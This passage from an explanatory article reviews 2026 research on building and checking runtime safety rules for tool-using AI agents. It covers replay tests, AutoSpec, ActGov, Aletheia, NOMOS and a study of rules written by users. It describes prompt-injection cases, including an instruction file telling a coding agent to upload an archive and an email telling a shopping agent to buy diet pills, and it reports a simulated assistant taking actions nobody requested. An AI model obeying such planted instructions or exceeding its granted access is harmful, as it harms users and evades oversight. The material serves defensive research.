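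Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots of this kind. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether several models could spot errors in falsified definitions of technical terms. For 69 of them, every model missed the error, and 62 of those involved a structural change, such as a removed detail. One definition describes spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the falsified version omits the quoted words. A model filled in the missing detail itself and accepted the definition. Proposing rules is a different task, but it also depends on noticing what is missing.

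Prompting can also cause both models to miss the same dangerous behaviour. If both consider one tool at a time, they may both miss a leak that requires two tools, and the overlap between their lists will not reveal the omission.

Capture-recapture can overestimate the total when the two sources work in different ways. SATORI, which reads specifications, and AGORA+, which studies recorded calls, found 838 and 793 valid conditions, with 464 in common. These counts give an estimated total of 1,432, but the answer key had only about 1,300. The estimate is too high because the tools have different strengths, which makes their overlap smaller than chance would predict. With two language models reading the same schema, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so Ana should treat the estimate of 4 missing rules as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

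## Checking and revising proposed rules

An estimate of how many rules are missing doesn't tell Ana which ones to add, or whether the rules she already has will get in her agent's way. She needs several checks to find out, because each kind of evidence reveals a different kind of mistake:

| Check | Evidence | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past runs that went well | False blocks |
| Review of failures | Past runs that went badly | Missing rules and rules that are too narrow |
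| Solver | The rules and a list of fixed conditions | Contradictions between them |
| Removal test | The same task with less access | Permissions the task doesn't need |
| Human judgement | What the owner wants | Rules that work but that nobody wants |

Checks that only compare a rule with the tool schemas, like those in NOMOS, cost almost nothing and can come before all of these.

### Replaying past runs

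A replay applies the proposed rules to recorded tool calls and counts how many they would have blocked. Ana's unmarked recordings were a poor guide to safety rules because they might include calls she would have objected to. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only calls from runs in which an agent without any rules completed its task, according to the benchmark's own scoring. For each combination of a rule and a tool, NOMOS calculates:

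refusal rate = calls the rule would refuse / all calls to that tool in successful runs

It flags the combination if the rate reaches 90%. The replay needs no language model, and it tracks what happened earlier in the run. For example, if a rule requires the customer's confirmation before each change, one "yes" in the recording permits only one change.

Yu and colleagues caught the phone company's reversed rule, which blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, by checking it against successful runs. The rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs (95.9%), while the same condition on the `resume_line` tool blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on `resume_line`. Without that repair, the rule would have interfered with about half of the 96 successful runs.

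The 90% threshold was chosen with this case in mind. A 100% threshold would have missed the phone company's rule, because the rule let two payment requests through. No airline or retail rule reached 90%, so the phone company's rule is the only faulty one that Yu and colleagues report catching this way.

A much lower threshold would flag good rules, such as the airline's confirmation rule, which blocked 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs. Yu and colleagues attribute most such blocks to the agent making a second change on a single confirmation, which the rule is meant to prevent. In live use, the agent can ask for another confirmation.

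A rule can pass the replay and still be wrong. The rule about basic economy flights stayed below the threshold even though it wrongly stops some passengers from changing cabin. The successful runs are also an imperfect standard, since 52 of the 239 successful retail runs violated policy at least once by Yu and colleagues' strict reading. Some of the refusals that count against a rule are therefore correct.

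The replay also tests rules poorly when the tools they cover are rarely called. No successful run used the airline's tool for sending compensation certificates, so the replay could not test the rule for that tool. Even 44 calls can be too few to expose a faulty rule. If the calls were independent, a rule that wrongly refused 5% of legitimate calls would still have about a 10% chance of refusing none of the 44.

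Replaying successful runs can't reveal that a rule blocks too little. The email rule that read `recipient` when the tool's input was `recipients` would never have blocked anything, so it would have passed the replay perfectly, as would an empty list of rules.

### Learning from failures

A failed run can show that a rule is missing or wrong, but someone usually has to explain what should have happened. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that explanation helps, using customer-service tasks in which the written policy differs from the benchmark's answer key. For example, an airline's policy allows insured customers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but the answer key also requires refunds for other unforeseen circumstances.

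After each task, a model reviewed the run and revised a set of notes on when the agent may use each tool. The agent then faced variations of the same problem. These are the success rates on the airline variations, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent:

| What the reviewing model received | Success |
|---|---|
| No notes or feedback | 1% |
| Whether the run passed or failed | 31% |
| The same, with an explanation of what the agent should have done | 74% |
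| A clarification of the policy written by a person | 90% |

A revision can also overcorrect. After the agent wrongly refused an insurance refund, the model broadened its note so much that the agent later approved an ineligible cancellation. Feedback on that second mistake led the model to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. If testing had stopped after the first correction, the agent would have kept the overly broad note.

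Choi and colleagues built these tasks from discrepancies that would normally count as errors in the answer key. The experiment therefore measures how well a model learns a requirement from feedback, whether or not the requirement is sensible. The agent must also interpret the notes itself, and no runtime check enforces them.

AutoSpec, the system in Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *AUTOSPEC*, revises formal rules and needs only a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for each trace. It starts from rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec, applies them to the labelled traces and collects the mistakes. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical formula to separate two sets of examples. If B is what the system knows about the traces, it looks for the shortest formula H such that:

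- B and H together imply "unsafe" for every unsafe trace that the rules missed
- B and H together don't imply "unsafe" for any safe trace that the rules flagged

The formula can use only a fixed library of conditions, with 16 to 24 for each kind of agent. Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with a rule that flags every network call:

1. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that download software packages. All nine use a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers.
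2. The rule misses a script that sends login credentials to an outsider, because the script reaches the network through another program. The script reads credentials and contacts an external host, so AutoSpec adds that combination as another reason to flag a trace.

The revised rule is:

(network_call ∧ ¬package_manager) ∨ (reads_credentials ∧ external_host)

AutoSpec can also add a condition to a rule or drop one. It generates many candidate edits without a language model, tests them on the labelled traces, and keeps the one with the best F1 score.

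Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces from an agent that runs code and 100 from a simulated household robot. Precision here is the share of flagged traces that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flagged:

| Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Code, written by experts | 54.4% | 97.4% |
| Code, revised by AutoSpec | 96.0% | 100% |
| Household, written by experts | 100% | 32.7% |
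| Household, revised by AutoSpec | 92.5% | 94.2% |

The experts' rules were too broad for code and too narrow for household tasks. AgentSpec's hand-written household rules had stopped every hazardous task in that paper's own test, so the 32.7% recall suggests that recall depends heavily on the choice of traces.

Ma and colleagues describe these results as coming from traces not used during AutoSpec's revision, but the numbers don't fit that description. The household counts add up to all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset. The code counts imply 38 unsafe traces for the experts' rules but 48 for AutoSpec's. A separate experiment, in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%, is more reliable. F1 on the unseen tasks was 95.7% for code tasks and 84.2% for household tasks.

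The code result may still overstate how well the method works. GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe code traces, and it was prompted to produce harmless operations that avoid triggering the library's security conditions. Traces of real work might be harder to separate from attacks.

AutoSpec also can't create new conditions. If Ana labelled a hundred traces but the library had no test for whether a path leads outside her project, AutoSpec could only approximate her rule with the conditions it had. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after revision to decide which conditions to add.

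### Searching for a violation

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines labelled runs, which cover only what has already happened, with a solver, which can search every case that a formal model allows. The system describes each proposed tool call by a fixed set of facts, such as whether the call deletes something and where each argument came from. Its rules refer only to those facts.

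ActGov develops the rules in a loop:

1. A language model drafts rules from the tool specifications, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks.
2. An agent carries out ordinary tasks under the rules. If a rule blocks a call that a task needs, the rule is too strict.
3. The agent also faces prompt injections. A successful attack exposes a gap.
4. The model proposes a small revision. Its instructions forbid exceptions for individual test cases, and they let it use attack records only to restrict the agent, never to grant new permissions.
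5. A solver called Z3 checks the revised rules against a fixed list of assertions. If it finds a violation, the model has to revise the rules again.

Z3 looks for a combination of facts r and a verdict v that the rules permit but an assertion forbids:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Suppose Ana's system records two facts about every write: whether the file is inside her project and whether the agent has read it. Her assertion requires every allowed write to be inside the project. If a draft rule allows the agent to write to any file it has read, Z3 will find a violation in which the rule allows a write to a file that the agent has read but that is outside the project. Once the rule also requires the file to be inside the project, no violation exists. Z3's result covers all four combinations of the two facts, so it proves that the revised rule satisfies the assertion.

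The guarantee covers only the assertions Z3 is given. If nobody has written one about copying private text into a web page, Z3 won't check for rules that allow it, however thorough its search.

The guarantee also depends on correct facts. If Ana's system uses the faulty text comparison to decide whether a file is inside the project, the proof will still be valid, but the agent will be able to overwrite her login settings. ActGov has a similar risk because a language model supplies some of the facts while the agent works, including whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content.

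In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 revised the rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them and adjusting the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used half of the combinations of tasks and attacks to develop the rules and the other half to test them. They ran the experiment on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Each cell shows the result without rules, then with ActGov:

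| Agent | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 6.9% → 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.1% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 6.1% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% → 43.3% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 3.6% → 0% |

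ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but few had succeeded without it. On AgentDyn, about 24 of 280 attacks on DeepSeek succeeded without rules and 2 with them, while its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by almost 17 percentage points.

The rules worked badly on tasks unlike the ones used to develop them. With rules developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo's. No attacks succeeded in either case, but an agent that can do very little is hard to exploit. Part of the reason for the poor transfer is that only 8 of the 19 rules in the published catalogue apply to both benchmarks. Some of the others are quite specific, such as a ban on checking a bank balance before a payment that doesn't require it.

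Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop without human review, using five rounds and half of the development data. DeepSeek completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks under rules it had written, but only about 30% under rules from Qwen or MiniMax. No more than 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any of the three rule sets. The rules from Qwen and MiniMax caused more false blocks, which a test that counted only attacks would have missed.

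### What a proof establishes

Proofs about ordinary software have the same limit. Suppose a developer proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing couldn't establish that, because there are too many inputs to try. But the proof doesn't cover programs with several threads, larger inputs, or failures other than memory errors.

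To protect Ana's login settings, a relevant property to prove is that `write_file` never writes outside its allowed directories. A proof that it never causes a memory error wouldn't protect the settings, because a program can overwrite them without any memory error. Proving the directory property would have ruled out the old path faults in the MCP filesystem server, provided the proof modelled symbolic links correctly. Someone would still have to choose which property to prove and decide whether `/home/ana/site` is the right directory to allow.

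### Removing one permission at a time

A developer can also test whether a restriction would stop a task by removing the permission and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the instruction files that coding agents read, such as `AGENTS.md`. An attacker can hide requests in these files, and the agent may carry them out along with its real work.

In the main example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the instruction file requires the agent to upload an archive to another computer first. A language model translates the file into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times with a different one removed, starting from the same project every time. The agent always receives the original instructions, so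 only its access changes.

Let Y be the result with every permission, Y₋ₚ the result without permission p, and A and A₋ₚ the access that the agent has in each case. Aletheia considers p unnecessary for the task if:

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A₋ₚ ⊊ A

Both results must pass the same tests, and the agent must actually have had less access in the restricted run. Removing a permission may not reduce access, because permissions can overlap. For example, if the agent may read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing.

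With GPT-5.5, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost 22 cents. However, every test used the same task, renaming a function. Renaming needs so little access that nearly any extra permission is unnecessary, which makes attacks easy to catch. Permission to publish a package would also be unnecessary for that task, but a developer might need it the next day.

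A failed restricted run doesn't prove that the permission was needed, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. A developer also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia finds unnecessary. Shi, Chen and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each rename the function, so the agent can do without either one but still needs the other.

If Ana's task succeeded without access to `/etc`, she would know that it can be done under a ban on writing there. She would have to repeat the test on many kinds of tasks before treating the ban as a standing rule. Ben's weekly edit of `/etc/hosts` would fail the same test, correctly showing that the ban would block his task.

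### Asking the user

None of these tests can show that a rule is wanted, so a person has to decide. But people may not set firm limits when given the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the errands and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

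One group approved or refused every action. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions in advance and sent only the doubtful ones to the user. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
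|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than when users approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most of the necessary actions. With model review, users made the final decision on every unrequested action because Claude had marked all seven as doubtful.

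The protection was weak mainly because people rarely decided in advance what to allow or forbid. Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent most of the unrequested actions back to the users, who approved 133 of 199. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead under "allow" rules.

Yan can't say why the standing-rules group approved so many requests. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so those requests went to more permissive participants. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overall even counting automatic blocks. Nineteen of the 35 participants joined in a later round that placed everyone in this group, but the result was similar without them, so the way participants joined doesn't seem to explain it either.

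The study counts an action as unrequested if it goes beyond the assigned task, but some users may have welcomed the help. Because of their rules, the assistant asked 31 people whether it could call the airport to confirm their flight, and all of them said yes. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

People may have avoided firm rules because the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Yet only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, even though every action in that category was unrequested and blocking them all would not have interfered with the day's tasks. People didn't know which actions were coming, so a cautious person could reasonably have decided not to rule them all out.

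Applying standing rules of this kind also requires identifying which tools they cover. Yan separately tested Claude Sonnet 5 on this task, giving it only each tool's name, description and input schema. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, it identified the main type of action for 90.0%, but its full set of labels matched the human answer for only 69.0%. In a simulation of "never" rules, its mistakes let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4% of the tools that should have been allowed. The human labels came from the same descriptions and schemas, so these figures don't count errors caused by inaccurate descriptions.

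Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it, and using their repeated decisions to propose narrower rules, such as permission to message one person. A replay could supply the examples. For the rule "write only inside `/home/ana/site/blog`", a reviewing tool could show Ana the edit to the home page that the rule would have blocked last month, instead of asking whether she approves of the rule.

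## Value of the rules in testing and at run time

Even after these checks, Ana's rules will make some mistakes, and the cost of a mistake depends on how she uses them. Suppose her agents make 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. A rule catches 90% of the dangerous calls and flags 1% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe calls | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
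| All calls | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The rule classifies about 99% of the calls correctly, but only 9 of its 109 alarms (8%) are real. There are 999 safe calls for every dangerous one, so even a low error rate on safe calls makes most of the alarms false.

If the 10,000 calls come from tests, someone has to investigate 109 alarms. That may take less work than it sounds, because a wrong rule tends to fail in the same way each time, so one correction can remove dozens of false alarms. A runtime check blocks 100 legitimate calls before anyone has looked at them and still lets one dangerous call through. Enforcing the rule is worthwhile only if the 9 correct blocks prevent more harm than the 100 false ones cause, so an average dangerous call must do more than 11 times as much harm as an average false block. Overwriting Ana's login settings would easily do that much harm, but saving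 a page under an untidy name wouldn't.

More generally, if a share p of calls are dangerous, and the rule flags a share r of the dangerous calls and a share f of the safe ones, the precision of its alarms is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If the rules flag 90% of dangerous calls and 1% of safe ones, their precision (the share of flagged calls that are dangerous) is 8% when one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 48% when one in 100 is, and 99% when half are.

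Benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of unsafe cases than everyday work does, so precision measured on them doesn't apply to everyday work. For example, 52 of the 100 household traces used to test AutoSpec were unsafe. The revised rules had 92.5% precision on those traces, but they flagged 4 of the 48 safe ones. If only one trace in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 1%.

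### Invariants in test programs

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LISA, which uses invariants written by a language model to find bugs that produce wrong answers without crashing the program. Fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of altered inputs, mostly detect crashes, so they miss these bugs.

LISA works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini writes a short program that calls several of a software library's functions in a plausible order.
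2. LISA collects guarantees about those functions from the documentation and from Daikon. A person removes any that contradict the documentation and adds documented ones that Daikon missed.
3. GPT-5.1 inserts the invariants into the program as assertions, which make the program fail if a condition is false.
4. LISA runs the program. If an assertion fails, the model has five attempts to correct, weaken or remove it. If the failure persists, a person decides whether it is a real bug.

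A bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, made the expression `0 OR 2` evaluate to 2 instead of 1, the value SQLite uses for "true". The bug didn't cause a crash, but it violated an assertion LISA had generated, which required the result to be 1.

Yang and colleagues put 25 old bugs back into five libraries. LISA found 12 of them. CITYWALK, another system in which a model writes tests, found 3, and the fuzzers from Google's OSS-Fuzz project found 2. LISA found 3 bugs without the collected guarantees, 4 with guarantees from the documentation alone, and 5 with those from Daikon alone. The version without guarantees is the closest to working from a schema.

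The study gives no false alarm rate. It counted a bug as found if a test failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, so a test with a wrong assertion that failed on both didn't count. A developer looking for unknown bugs has no corrected version and would have to investigate those failures too. The repair step could also hide a bug, because the model might weaken a correct assertion until the faulty program satisfied it.

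Yang and colleagues report that two experienced programmers needed about five minutes per function to prepare the guarantees. At that rate, covering all 289 of SQLite's public functions would take about 24 hours, although a developer could start with the most important ones. Yang and colleagues don't report what the models cost.

### Invariants in source code

When a model searches code for vulnerabilities, it usually reports what looks dangerous but doesn't record why the rest seemed safe. In *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), whenever the model judges a piece of code to be safe, it adds the assumption behind that judgement to the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assertion. If it finds one, a model decides whether the code is faulty or the assumption was wrong. If the assumption was wrong, the model revises the assertion.

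For example, Little CMS, a library for converting colours, has a function that checks that two descriptions of an image have the same number of colour channels. The function skips this check for a special wildcard format, but a model reading the code could easily conclude that the numbers always match. An attacker can use the exception to supply a file that declares 13 channels where the library expects 1, and the program later reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. An assertion that the two numbers are equal fails as soon as they differ, which gives the fuzzer a much easier target than the memory error.

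Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, in 36 audits of open-source software containing 63 known bugs:

| System and model | Known bugs found | New bugs found | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 76 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Code-Augur, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 62 | $2.19 |
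| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 18 | $0.30 |

Code-Augur and Claude Code found almost the same number of known bugs, so Code-Augur's advantage comes mainly from the new ones. With Sonnet, Code-Augur cost about $14 per bug, compared with $7 for Claude Code, and its 37 additional bugs cost about $29 each. Switching to DeepSeek, the cheaper model, changed the cost far more than switching systems did. Code-Augur with DeepSeek found more bugs than Claude Code with Sonnet, for about a seventh of the price.

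Broken invariants led directly to 45 of the 117 bugs that Code-Augur found with Sonnet and 30 of the 100 it found with DeepSeek. Luo and colleagues didn't run the system without invariants, so it might have found some of these bugs anyway.

Every bug in the table comes with an input that reproduces it, which keeps false alarms out of the results. But Luo and colleagues don't report how many assertions were wrong, or how much of the cost went into revising them. The program stops only the first time an input breaks a particular assertion, so a wrong assertion doesn't cause thousands of investigations. Still, Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the system, warns that a model could get stuck in a costly series of bad revisions.

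Outside the benchmarks, Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them. The researchers checked each finding by hand before reporting it, but they don't say how many they rejected.

One of Code-Augur's invariants concerned gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. It required the number of visible satellites to be at most 184, the size of the array that stores them. A malicious packet could report a higher number and make the program read past the end of the array. The developers' first fix limited a single loop, but the invariant would still have failed because other parts of the program kept the excessive number. They later limited the number in about ten places where it entered the program.

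The developers then learned that one genuine receiver could report 230 satellites, so they enlarged the array. As with the video settings that SATORI flagged at Vimeo, a violation showed that something was wrong, but people had to decide what to change. As a runtime check, the same invariant would have rejected data from a working receiver until someone raised the limit, though that would have been better than a memory error. Luo and colleagues traced these events through the project's history and are still discussing with the developers whether to add the invariant to gpsd.

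### Enforcing rules on an agent

The clearest figures on enforcement come from NOMOS, whose rules come from written policies rather than schemas. Yu and colleagues ran customer-service agents on gemma-4-26B with and without the compiled rules, and used a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations:

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
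| State-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that violated the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The retail agent changed data almost as often with the rules as without them, so it didn't avoid violations merely by doing less. Most of its remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. For instance, no compiled rule covered the policy's limits on where refunds may go or its ban on exchanging an item for itself, and these two gaps accounted for 21 of the 40 violations.

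The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. Yu and colleagues' main figures assume that the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without rules fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with rules are 2.6% and 5.3%. The interpretation also affects the count of false blocks. A frontier model reviewed 109 calls that the rules would have refused in otherwise successful runs and considered 57 of them permissible. In 48 of these, the disagreement was about whether an earlier confirmation still counted.

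These agents broke the rules so often that most alarms were bound to be correct. A more reliable agent would break the rules less often but might trigger just as many false blocks, so the precision of the alarms would fall even with the same rules.

The airline tasks also favour strict rules. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the rules raised task success from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). But the agent made only 28 state-changing calls in those runs, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change to the database, and a rule that blocked every change would have done well on those tasks too.

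### What happens after a block

A block costs less if the agent can recover from it. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, tested three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, the benchmark on which ActGov's rules reduced attacks but also stopped some legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a policy for each task from the user's request, the tool schemas and worked examples, and people checked the policies. The agent ran on Qwen3 235B:

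| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no policy |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 percentage points |
| Give a general warning and let the agent continue | −10.5 percentage points |
| Explain the broken rule and where to find permitted values | +6.5 percentage points |

The attack success rate fell to about zero in all three cases, so the response made little difference to safety, though it greatly affected usefulness. In one task, the agent must reorder a shirt, but an email it reads during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills. Ending the run prevents the wrong purchase, but the user doesn't get the shirt. An explanation can direct the agent back to the order history, where it can find the right product.

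Many of these blocks were correct, so the experiment measures the harm from all blocks, not just false ones. An explanation helps only if the agent has a permitted way to finish the task. The policies Opus wrote for AgentDojo were too strict for some tasks, and the success rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, fell despite the explanations.

### The Slack trade-off

NOMOS's rules for AgentDojo's Slack tasks often left the agent with no permitted way to finish. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one themselves and compiled it. In the first version, the `recipient` mismatch that disabled the email rule also disabled one of the Slack rules for most of its tools, and all 15 successful attacks went through this gap. The broader condition that NOMOS substituted blocks a call if the user didn't name its target:

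| Rules | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Before the repair | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| After the repair | 0% | 14.3% |

Repairing the rule stopped the remaining attacks, but the repaired rule disrupted ordinary tasks more than the broken one had. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an article that Bob posted, the rules block the link in Bob's message because the user didn't name it, just as they would block an attacker's link.

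Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. It prevented 15 successes in 105 attacks and cost 9 of the 21 ordinary tasks. Let q be the share of tasks in which an attack occurs, D the harm from a successful attack, and c the value of an ordinary task. Ignoring any effect on the user's task during an attack, the repair pays off if

q × (15/105) × D > (1 − q) × (9/21) × c

If one task in ten contains an attack, a successful attack must do at least 27 times as much harm as losing an ordinary task for the repaired rules to be worthwhile. If one task in 1,000 does, the threshold is about 3,000 times. At that lower attack rate, the rules before the repair had a lower threshold, about 600 times, when compared with no rules.

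Slack is an extreme case. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, NOMOS reduced attack success from 7.3% to zero, but also reduced ordinary task success from 87.5% to 65.0%. With Sapien's task policies, which can refer to data the agent has looked up, the agent completed at most 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

### Compiling once or asking a model every time

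Instead of compiling rules, a developer can ask a model to read the conversation and judge each state-changing call. Yu and colleagues built such a verifier, modelled on a system called PolicyGuard, and compared it with NOMOS on 250 airline runs:

| | Compiled rules | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for checks during the runs | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per run | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Success in a single attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |
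| Success in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The differences in task success could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues don't report the verifier's violation rate, so the comparison doesn't show which method enforced the policy better.

Compiling the airline rules took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a frontier model and had no usage fee with gemma on the researchers' own hardware. After that, each decision took about 3 microseconds. The verifier made about 1.4 model calls per run, so after 29 runs it had made more calls than the compilation. Using a cheaper local model as the verifier reduced the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts to 16.0%.

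These figures leave out the human work of preparing NOMOS's conditions, and someone has to recompile the rules whenever the policy changes. For a small tool that an agent rarely uses, asking a model each time may be cheaper overall.

The two methods can also work together, with the model reviewing only the calls that a rule flags. In the example of 10,000 calls, the model would review 109 instead of all 10,000. If it cleared 90 of the 100 false alarms and upheld all 9 correct flags, Ana would have 10 false blocks instead of 100. The tenth dangerous call would still go through because the rule never flagged it.
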